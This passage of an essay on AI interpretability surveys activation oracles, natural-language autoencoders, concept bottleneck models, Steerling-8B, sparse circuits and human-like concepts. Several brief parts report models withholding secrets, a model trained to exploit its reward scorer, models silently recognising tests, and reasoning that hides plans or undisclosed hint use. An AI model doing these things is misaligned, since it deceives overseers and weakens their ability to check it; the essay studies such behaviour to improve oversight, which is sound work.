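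Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about these lists of numbers. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model under study, called the target, on some text and copy its activations at one or more tokens.
2. Write a question for a second model, the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and put a question mark in front of it as a placeholder for each activation.
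3. Add each copied activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Train the oracle to give the right answer, using questions whose answers the researchers already know.

The third step needs some care, because activations from different places can be of very different sizes. If *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and *v* is the copied one, the researchers replace *h* with

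*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The addition keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the same length as *h*.

About a million training examples came from three kinds of task. In the first, the oracle answered questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it was given. This third task needs no human labels, so the researchers could make as many examples as they liked.

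They then tested the oracles on models that withhold information. Other researchers had trained one set of models to help a user guess a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. On another test, where a model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks, including methods that only ask the target model questions.

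*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds the restriction that a decoder can learn about the target's activations only through a short list of concepts. The researchers divide a passage from the web into a beginning, a middle and an end. An encoder turns the activations into the list, choosing from a larger set of concepts that it learns during training. The decoder has to use this list to predict the end of the passage, so people can examine the concepts behind its answer. But the encoder chooses concepts because they help with prediction, and people still have to work out what they mean. Some concepts also stop being used during training unless the researchers add a correction.

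### Rebuilding the activation from its description

An oracle can learn only from questions with known answers, and nobody knows the correct description of most activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem with a pair of models they call a natural-language autoencoder. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from only that description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse.

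The researchers trained both models together. They sampled descriptions of each activation and rewarded the verbalizer for those that led to a closer reconstruction. Meanwhile, they adjusted the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error. They scored the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation).

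A score of 0 means the description was no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the reconstruction had 70 percent less error than guessing the average would.

The score doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In some early runs, they became garbled while the score kept rising, because the two models had developed a code of their own. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

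The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean history got the general subject right but included a source that the text did not mention. False claims remained common throughout training, but the researchers found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

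The researchers' strongest evidence that the descriptions capture something real comes from editing them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words such as "carrots", and had the reconstructor turn both versions of the description into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation. The model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd.

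Adding any activation connected with mice might make the model write about mice, but the researchers avoided this problem when they returned to the request for an odd number. They edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the goal, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward and not just which words it was likely to produce.

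Length is a problem for these descriptions too. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, or nearly four million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 250 hours, and they would cover only one stage of the network. Researchers can have another language model search or summarize the descriptions, but that adds a second explanation layer, which they also have to check.

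### Whether the description comes from the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) questions whether tests of these methods show what they seem to show. In many of the tests, the text the target read already contains the answer. If a describing model can answer just as well from that text alone, its success is no evidence that it learned anything about the target from the activations. The paper reports that the describing model could do this on some tasks.

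The describing model may also add information that the target lacks. Suppose the target reads a sentence about Lyon, and someone asks the describing model which country the target is representing. It might detect Lyon in the activations and answer "France", even if the target had not learned where Lyon is. The answer would then misdescribe the target, even though Lyon is in France.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests, so they use those tests only to compare their own systems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a harder version of the problem, in which an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Hiding the text from the oracle therefore does not rule out answers based on it. The paper recommends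 improving the training conversations and using activations from several tokens and stages at once, but presents these changes as a partial remedy.

The secret words are a better test because they do not appear in the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on the ordinary version of the target, before anyone taught the target a secret. When the oracle did better than guessing, the information must therefore have come from the activations. But it was wrong about four times out of five, so an investigator could use its answers as suggestions, while a user who needed one reliable explanation could not depend on them.

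Another impressive result is less convincing on this point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out what was wrong with a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about these errors from made-up documents about an Oxford study. With the autoencoder's help, the agent could find the cause without seeing any of the training data, and some descriptions named the Oxford study directly. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the study too. It may have read about the study in the activations, or recalled it when they suggested something related. This made little difference to the investigation, since the agent found the cause either way.

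### When an explanation layer is enough

Whether a separate layer is enough depends on what the user needs to know and whether anyone can check its explanations. Someone who only needs to decide whether to accept an answer can often check the explanation against facts outside the system. The doctor can look up tetracycline, the engineer can inspect the ground under the dam, and anyone can add 36 and 59 the way they learned at school. These explanations are useful even if the system reached its answer in a quite different way.

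A user who wants to know what would change a decision, or whether the system is faulty, needs to check the explanation against the computation. The bank can sometimes do this without looking inside the system, by changing the applicant's record and running the score again. But changing one thing at a time can mislead. If the applicant's postcode and missed payments are each enough for a refusal, removing only one won't change the result, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. The bank also has to try removing both together.

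When the two supervisors see an automatic system do something strange, an explanation is useful if it gives them something to check. If they are told that the system closed a valve because a tank was overheating, they can read a separate thermometer. Being told only that closing the valve was the best course may make them more confident without making them any more likely to be right.

An explanation that nobody can confirm immediately may still lead to evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to reply, as though the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and when they searched it they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left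 the answer in the original language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same method to look for signs that a model had recognised it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned this in more than 5 percent of the transcripts, and in seven of those evaluations the model never wrote it down. The rate fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and it rose or fell as they expected when they altered the model's activations. But they could not directly check what the model had recognised, and in another evaluation the method missed suspicions that the model had written down. They recommend using the rates only for comparison.

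When a decision is too important to rest on an explanation nobody can check, it may be better to change the computation. For this reason, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions, and some developers want to design models so that their reasoning stays readable.

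## Building the computation around human concepts

Built-in concepts are human concepts that a computation must use to reach its output. Some of the program's reasons are then steps in its own computation, so it does not need a second program to work them out. Expert systems had built-in concepts because people wrote their rules. Building concepts into a program that learns from examples is harder because nobody chooses its individual steps.

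### Dividing a problem into named parts

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict, such as "won" or "not won" for a chess position. A learning program can build the tree from examples. It picks the question that best separates the won positions from the rest, splits the examples by the answer, and repeats this with each part. By the early 1980s such programs could classify the positions in small chess endings correctly, but chess experts could not understand the trees. Each question made sense, but the order followed no plan a player would recognise.

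Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, described a remedy in *Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1987). In one chess ending he studied, White has a king and a pawn one square from promotion, and Black has a king and rook. A chess expert first divided the ending into smaller, named questions, such as whether White can safely capture the rook, or whether Black can delay the promotion. The program learned a small decision tree for each question from features and examples that the expert chose. The answers then became the features for a tree at the next level up.

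Sorting the features into questions makes the trees shorter because each tree has fewer inputs. With 12 yes-or-no features, a single tree could have up to 4,096 (2¹²) end points. If an expert sorts the features into four yes-or-no questions with three features each, the tree for each question has at most eight end points, and the tree that combines the four answers has at most 16. That makes at most 48 in all, and nobody has to read more than 16 at a time. Most learned trees are much smaller than these limits, but they shrink for the same reason.

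This works only if the expert has divided the problem into the right questions. Suppose that in some positions the result depends on exactly where the rook stands, but the answer to the question about the rook is only yes or no. The tree above it lacks that detail and gets those positions wrong, so the expert has to add another question.

The method also takes a lot of an expert's time, though ordinary rule learning is less automatic than it looks. Slatter pointed out in *Cognitive emulation in expert system design* that a specialist usually chooses the concepts, features and examples, so even these learned rules reflect the specialist's view of the subject.

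### Concept bottlenecks

Shapiro's features were things a program could read off a chessboard. An X-ray offers only the brightness of each dot, and nobody can write a formula that turns those numbers into "bone spur". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, had a neural network learn that step. Their models work in two stages:

*c* = *g*(*x*), then *y* = *f*(*c*).

Here *x* is the X-ray, *c* is a list of scores for concepts that radiologists use, and *y* is the grade of arthritis. The second stage does not receive the X-ray, so all its information about the patient must come from the list.

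Suppose, as an invented example, that the second stage grades arthritis from 0 to 3 with the formula

grade = 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 1.5 × spur,

where narrowing of the joint runs from 0 to 3 and the spur score from 0 to 1. The model looks at an X-ray and reports a narrowing of 2 and a spur score of 0.9. The grade is 0.2 + 1.0 + 1.35 = 2.55, which rounds to the most severe. The doctor looks at the supposed spur, sees that it is a flaw in the image, and sets the score to 0. The grade falls to 1.2, which rounds to 1. She has corrected the machine in her own vocabulary, and the correction changed what it did, as Michie and Johnston had wanted.

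But this shows her only how the model would respond. Koh and colleagues note that a swollen knee may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. In that case, reducing the swelling would not cure the patient, even though lowering the swelling score would lower the model's grade.

They trained the two stages in several ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept values. In joint training, both stages learn together, and the network tries to minimise

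error in *y* + λ × error in *c*,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. They tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 species of bird with 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds given the wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Concepts, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
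| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Building the model around the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knees and reduced it slightly on the birds. The knees were a favourable case because radiologists use those same ten features to decide the grade, and few subjects have such a complete list.

Using concepts made bird classification more accurate when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues trained the models on images with each species pasted onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 63 percent of the birds, while the jointly trained concept model misclassified 48 percent. A black wing looks much the same in front of a forest or a coffee shop, so a model that has to identify the wing's color relies less on the background.

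Corrections also worked well. When the researchers replaced just two of the knee concepts with their true values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But a program simulated the doctor by copying the true values from the dataset, so the corrections were always accurate and always started with the right concepts.

In one knee model, corrections made the grades slightly worse. The researchers had set λ very low in that model, so training gave much more weight to the grade than to the concepts. Its concept scores had come to represent something other than the concepts they were named after.

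### Scores that carry more than their names

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond what its name describes. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how easily this happens in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images. They then trained one network to report two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network to decide from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even.

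The correct answer for both concepts was always no, so the second network should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69 percent of the time. The scores were degrees of confidence rather than yes-or-no answers, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The second network learned to use these small differences. A user who read the explanation would conclude that being a 4 helps to decide whether a digit is odd, even though none of the images showed a 4.

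The first network in this experiment finished training before odd and even were introduced, so its training did not reward it for passing along extra information. Leakage gets worse when both stages train together and the list of concepts is too short. Mahinpei and colleagues created a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if at least two are true. They included only two of the concepts in the model's list.

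If the model's scores conveyed only the two known concepts, it could correctly rank at most 87.5 percent of pairs consisting of one case where the answer is yes and one where it is no. The known concepts agree half the time, and then they determine the answer; otherwise the answer depends on the missing concept. The model would have to guess only when the known concepts disagree in both cases, which happens in a quarter of pairs, and half of those guesses would be right. The actual model ranked 99.9 percent of pairs correctly, so its scores for the two known concepts must also have carried information about the third.

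In the language of information theory, a concept leaks if

*I*(score; answer) > *I*(true value; answer),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another.

Leakage matters most when someone corrects a score. If the spur score also contains some information about the patient's age, the doctor who sets it to 0 deletes that information too, and the grade may change for a reason she cannot see. Rounding every score to a plain yes or no reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a good deal about an image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raises the related concern that the first stage may get a concept right by using something other than the concept.

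Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is worth having because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list for identifying animals lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will be bad at recognising reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model so that it also performs well when someone has replaced every concept with its true value. It then learns to respond properly to corrections while still using information from outside the list.

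That suits a doctor who wants accurate grades and the ability to correct them. It is less useful to someone who wants a full explanation of a grade. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its answers, whether or not it is leaky. This seems hasty, because if a model used only the concepts on its list, a user could reconstruct every answer from them, including the wrong ones.

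A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no leakage gets its answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The concepts carry no hidden information about the answer because they play no part in producing it.

### Language models with named concepts

A language model has to write about anything, so ten concepts or even 112 are not enough. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extends the method to classifying text, with datasets of more than 500,000 examples, and to generating it. An earlier method required several GPT-4 queries per text, and its developers had tested it on only 250 texts. The 2024 paper claims that its models give faithful explanations. *Concept Layers* (2025) objects that these models still need another language model to propose the concepts,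 that each model suits only one task, and that the concepts enter only at the last stage of the network.

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

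*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. No existing list of concepts covered the whole web, so the company used software to tag millions of documents, then merged hundreds of millions of tags into about 33,000 concepts. Each concept has a short label, a one-sentence description and some typical words. A second program then marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training text, which totaled more than a trillion tokens.

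The concepts sit between the main network and the stage that chooses words. For every word it might write, the model computes a score that is a plain sum:

score = contributions of all the concepts + remainder.

Suppose the word "fracture" has a score of 3.5, with 2.0 from a concept about bone injuries, 0.7 from one about clinical tone, and 0.8 from the remainder. If a user switches off the bone-injury concept, the score drops to 1.5 and the model will probably write something else. The sum is exact, so nobody has to estimate how much a concept contributed.

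*Guide Labs' Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, says that more than 84 percent of the contributions come from concepts rather than the remainder. This figure includes about 100,000 further concepts that the model discovered itself, so it does not measure how much of the model's output depends on ideas that people had already named. Someone trying to work out what a discovered concept means is in much the same position as someone reading raw activations.

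The announcement also says that the model can trace its output to the training data that "drove" it. The later paper claims only to find training text that the model represents similarly, and says outright that this does not show influence. Madsen and colleagues also say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The network that determines which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. They acknowledge leakage too, giving the example of a concept labelled "sports" that might also carry information about gender.

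A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the concern that the company had trained the concepts to look right without really affecting the output. The sum addresses part of this concern, since the contributions do add up to the score. It does not show that a concept labelled "bone injuries" contains only bone injuries, or that a user who changes it will get the result the label suggests.

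Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested this in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases and asked which patients needed urgent help. It recognised 47 of the 132 dangerous cases that physicians had written for the study. For each case, the researchers changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with recognising that kind of danger.

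The best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers, so the model recognised fewer dangers than before. Oddly, this setting switched the danger concepts off. Switching off 20 random concepts corrected 26 misses and spoiled 29 correct answers, which is not statistically different. The edits seem to have changed the model's answers without making it more sensitive to danger.

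The test put Steerling at a disadvantage in some ways. Guide Labs had released only a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions, and a program judged its replies by looking for certain words. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but the list covers the web in general, so it may not have included anything close to "needs an ambulance". A model trained for the job, with a list that doctors had drawn up, might do better. For now, the company's evidence shows that the concepts contribute to the output, and the only independent test found that people could not use them to correct a serious error.

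In the same study, the best results came from a different model with no built-in concepts. The researchers compared its activations in cases it had got right and cases it had missed, then shifted its activations towards those from the correct cases. This corrected 19 of 79 misses, about a quarter, but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

### Networks with most of the connections removed

Another approach lets the network learn its own concepts but makes its computation small enough to read. OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao described it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part affects another, and in an ordinary transformer nearly every part affects many others. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest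 weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

To find out how a model did a particular job, researchers removed as many parts as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining parts formed a circuit that they could draw as a diagram. They confirmed that the circuit could do the job with the rest of the network disabled, and that the network failed without the circuit.

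One task was to close a quotation in Python code, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. In the circuit, one part detects that there is a quotation mark and another records which kind. A later part copies the kind from the opening mark to the end. A programmer would describe the task in almost the same words, although nobody had given the model these concepts.

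A circuit for counting brackets was more useful because it revealed a weakness. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a long enough text diluted the average. The researchers correctly predicted that this would cause errors.

But the tasks were very simple, and the models were tiny compared with the ones people use. The models also needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary networks. Larger sparse models were more capable at a given level of readability, but the researchers did not know how to keep the circuits readable in much bigger ones. Even if they learned how, a thousand circuits as clear as the one for quotation marks would be too many for a person to follow at once.

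### Reasoning in words

Michie and Johnston thought that cooperating factory robots should signal to each other in synthesised speech instead of by wires, radio or infrared. Speech is slow, but it would let human supervisors follow the work by listening, without taking the robots apart. Researchers at Edinburgh had already shown that this could work.

Similarly, a developer can have a language model do its longer reasoning in ordinary language, as a chain of thought that people or other programs can read. The model could instead pass activations from one step to the next without turning them into words. This can carry more information, as radio would between robots, but nobody can read it.

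Listening to the robots is a reliable check only if speech is their sole channel. If they also had radio, they could settle everything over it while they kept talking as before. A language model always has a second channel, because it does a lot of computation in its activations for every word it writes, so its written reasoning can leave out what mattered.

Training can make this worse, whether or not developers train on the reasoning itself. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two dangers identified in earlier research. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to keep the same plan without writing it down. If they reward only the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning informative, and the model may also learn to obscure what matters.

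The paper tries to avoid this by adjusting the model's activations while it runs, instead of changing its training, so that its output discloses when a hint has influenced the answer. In the largest of three models, on one set of questions, disclosure rose by 26 percentage points and undisclosed use of the hint fell from 31 to 5 percent. The effect was much smaller on other questions, and the two smaller models hardly changed.

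In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less legible. A developer who treats legibility as a by-product can lose it in the next model without deciding to. To keep it, the developer would have to measure it during training and be willing to reject a method that improved the model's answers but produced reasoning people could not follow.

### What readability costs

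Michie and Johnston answered the technomorphic objection, that all this wastes a good machine, by arguing that machines, unlike people, keep getting cheaper. This is a good argument when the extra cost is modest. But if a sparse network needs 100 times as much computing as an ordinary one, and the price of computing halves every two years, it would take about 13 years to become as cheap as the ordinary network is today. By then, competitors will have used the same fall in prices to build larger opaque models.

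Rudin denies that interpretability has to reduce accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of convictions, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones once someone has prepared the data carefully. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found three short rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS in data from a Florida county.

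She also argues that we can expect such models to exist, because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Madsen and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same fact: equally accurate models can reach their answers in different ways, so an explanation of one may reveal more about which model training happened to produce than about the problem.

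Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong for credit scores and court records, and the knee X-ray results are consistent with it. It is weaker for language, because text does not come with labelled features such as "irony" or "threat". Nobody has written a short set of rules that can translate a contract, and Rudin does not claim that anyone has. For language models, the question is whether building them around human concepts reduces performance more as they get larger.

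In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what people knew about the subject, which helped at first. Then a general method that used much more computing overtook them, and the built-in knowledge held progress back. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

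Sutton's history is about performance, and Michie and Johnston could accept all of it, since they never complained that Thompson's table played badly. But Sutton's argument still matters to anyone selling a readable model, because customers may choose a less readable one that performs better.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept stage, over a thousandfold range of computing, and found that the stage caused a small disadvantage that did not grow as computing increased. The stage makes up 4 percent of Steerling's parameters and would be under 1 percent of a much larger model's. Steerling scores within about 10 percent of comparable models that used between 2 and 16 times as much computing. The company made all these measurements itself, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them because it released the model without its training code. Steerling is also far smaller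 than the leading models.

Sutton's objection may not apply to Guide Labs' method, partly because software drew up the list of concepts from an enormous amount of text and the model can add its own. But nobody has named the concepts the model adds, so the more it relies on them, the less of the model people can understand.

Engineers had much the same dispute about expert systems. Slatter concluded that these systems should copy the way experts think, but only selectively. People forget, handle probabilities badly and disagree with one another, and a system that copied an expert completely could never do better than that expert. In one study, rules that a program had learned from examples diagnosed soybean diseases better than rules from a specialist. But experts know a great deal that formal methods lack, and users are more likely to accept a system whose reasoning they can follow.

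Under his decision rule, designers should copy a mental process only if existing methods cannot meet the requirements, psychologists understand the process, and suitable software exists. Copying it should not seriously harm other goals, such as efficiency, unless there is no other way to solve the problem. Understandability is one of the requirements, so the rule allows Michie and Johnston's remedy when nothing else makes a system understandable enough.

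Slatter also mentions a way to keep human-readable rules without losing as much speed. Engineers sometimes collect an expert's knowledge as separate rules, have a program compile them into a compact form that runs faster, and translate back when a user wants an explanation. The explanation is faithful if the compiled version always gives the same answers as the rules, for the same reasons. This is much safer than starting with an opaque system and looking for rules that seem to fit it, because the compiled version is derived from the readable rules.

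### Whether readable models help people

All of this effort assumes that people make better decisions with a model they can see into. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), with about 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model's estimates. The model used either two features or eight, and it either showed the exact weight of each feature or was a black box.

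People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, so they understood it in the sense that they could carry out its calculation. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than the others did. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its weights were worse at noticing and correcting it than people shown a black box. For example, the model greatly overpriced a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it counted the extra bathrooms at the usual rate.

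The researchers suggested that the participants had too much to look at. Someone checking how the numbers add up may not stop to ask why a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The participants were also not estate agents and had little at stake. A radiologist who knows what a bone spur looks like has a better chance of noticing when one has been wrongly identified, and the doctor in the arthritis example has something definite to check on the X-ray.

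Slatter's paper also cites Mycin as a technical success that its intended users never accepted in daily practice, even though it could explain its reasoning. The explanations may have made Mycin easier to trust, but they were not enough to get doctors to use it.

Designers therefore have to test a readable model with the people who will use it, on cases where it is wrong. They may find that something simpler helps more. The people pricing apartments would have benefited from a warning that the model's training data included hardly any apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and that warning can be added to a black box as easily as to a transparent model.

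## Whether models trained on human language already share human concepts

Michie and Johnston assumed that a machine's representation would be foreign to people unless someone designed it otherwise. That was reasonable in 1984, when Thompson's table had come from the rules of chess alone. A language model, however, learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and it can predict that writing better if it groups things as people do. Training may therefore have supplied some of what Michie and Johnston wanted designers to build.

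Language models plainly have the same words as people, one of the five things that two thinkers might share. Most research is about whether they also apply those words to the same things and organise their concepts in a similar way.

### How researchers measure similarity

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. There is no correct answer, but someone who picks the flamingo is probably separating living things from manufactured ones.

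The choice depends on all three objects. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, according to *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). Researchers handle this by giving each pair a similarity score, *s*, and using the scores to predict choices. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual formula. The chance that someone pairs *i* with *j* when the third object is *k* is

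e^*s*(*i*,*j*) / (e^*s*(*i*,*j*) + e^*s*(*i*,*k*) + e^*s*(*j*,*k*)),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose tomato and milk score 2, milk and table 1, and tomato and table 0. People would then pair the tomato with the milk about 67 percent of the time. Now replace the table with wine, which scores 3 with milk and 2 with tomato. They would pair the tomato with the milk only 21 percent of the time, although the similarity between those two has not changed.

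To compare a person with a model, researchers line up the two sets of scores. Here are the scores for the tomato, the milk and the table, with two invented models:

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and milk | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Milk and table | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tomato and table | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Model A uses a different scale, but its scores rise and fall exactly with the person's, so the correlation is 1. Model B rates milk as a better match for the table than for the tomato, and its correlation with the person is 0.5. A real comparison uses many more pairs, since even 48 objects make 1,128.

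A high correlation between a model's judgements and people's means that the two follow the same pattern, but it does not show that the model uses this pattern in other tasks.

### Everyday objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested two models, both now old, on the odd-one-out task. They gave descriptions of the objects to ChatGPT-3.5 and pictures of them to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so the researchers used about 4.7 million, to match the size of a collection of human judgements.

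Du and colleagues then described each object with 66 numbers, chosen so that objects a model tended to pair had similar numbers. They kept 66 dimensions to match earlier work on people, though predictions had stopped improving at about 60. We therefore shouldn't make much of people and models having the same number of dimensions.

People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had dimensions for the colours white, red and black, and for tubular and rounded shapes. The models had some narrower dimensions that people lacked, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats. Du and colleagues point out that people can recognise a vegetable, but may count it as food when they compare it with other things.

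The lack of colour is unsurprising in a text-only model, but Gemini was given the pictures. Later vision models may do better. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked such models to judge how similar natural objects were, and found that the main dimensions behind the answers closely matched those of human perception.

Du and colleagues also compared people with two models whose activations anyone can read, using 48 objects. They did this in two ways, by asking the model to choose and by measuring how far apart the objects were in its activations:

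| Model | Correlation with people, from choices | Correlation with people, from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (text and images) | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.51 | 0.49 |

For Qwen2-VL, the two methods correlated with each other at only 0.38. The model's answers were much more humanlike than the distances between its activations.

This might only mean that distance is a crude measure. It weights every number in the activations equally, including those that encode grammar or layout, while the model may draw on just the relevant ones when asked about similarity. But the model may instead have learned from human writing how people answer such questions, without sorting objects that way for any other purpose. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

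Comparisons with the brain are also correlational. Du and colleagues found that their models' dimensions matched activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a close match for models trained only on text. These results make it less likely that the resemblance is an accident of one task.

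### Robins and penguins

People think of some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models represent these differences in typicality, using ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s for 1,049 items in 34 categories. The study covered more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

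They first used a program to sort each model's representations of the items into groups, then compared those groups with the human categories. The score is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce and 1 when the groups are identical. At the best layer, models averaged about 0.55. Size mattered little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60.

Then they measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the result with people's ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, but BERT again did better, at 0.38. In general, the layers that were best at separating categories were worse at ranking the items within them.

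If this is right, a user and a model might agree that something is a case of measles but differ over whether it is a typical case. A doctor who heard the word "typical" could then form the wrong picture. But Shani and colleagues measured distances instead of asking the models which birds were typical, and distances were also the less human-like measure for Qwen2-VL. They could not test the leading commercial models because the companies do not release the activations. Their result shows that typicality is hard to find in a simple distance, which leaves open whether a model can use it.

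Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts too much. They score a set of categories by adding two costs:

cost = information about the item that its category gives + β × average spread within categories.

If eight items fall into two groups of four, knowing an item's group gives one bit of information. Four groups of two give two bits, but the items in each group can be more alike, so the spread is smaller. The measure adds the bits to the spread multiplied by a weight, β, and a lower total is better. With β set to 1, the groups derived from every model had a lower total than the human categories did. The researchers take this to mean that people keep extra detail because it helps them reason flexibly.

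The comparison favours the models because the sorting program looks for groups with little spread, and nobody designed human categories to have little spread. The study also found no correlation between a model's score in this comparison and its results on a broad test of knowledge. The weak typicality correlations are therefore better evidence that the models differ from people than these scores are.

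### Training a model to agree with people

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with vision models, where they found a weakness at a different level. These models often recognised the boundary of a category but did badly when the three objects being compared had little in common. One model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

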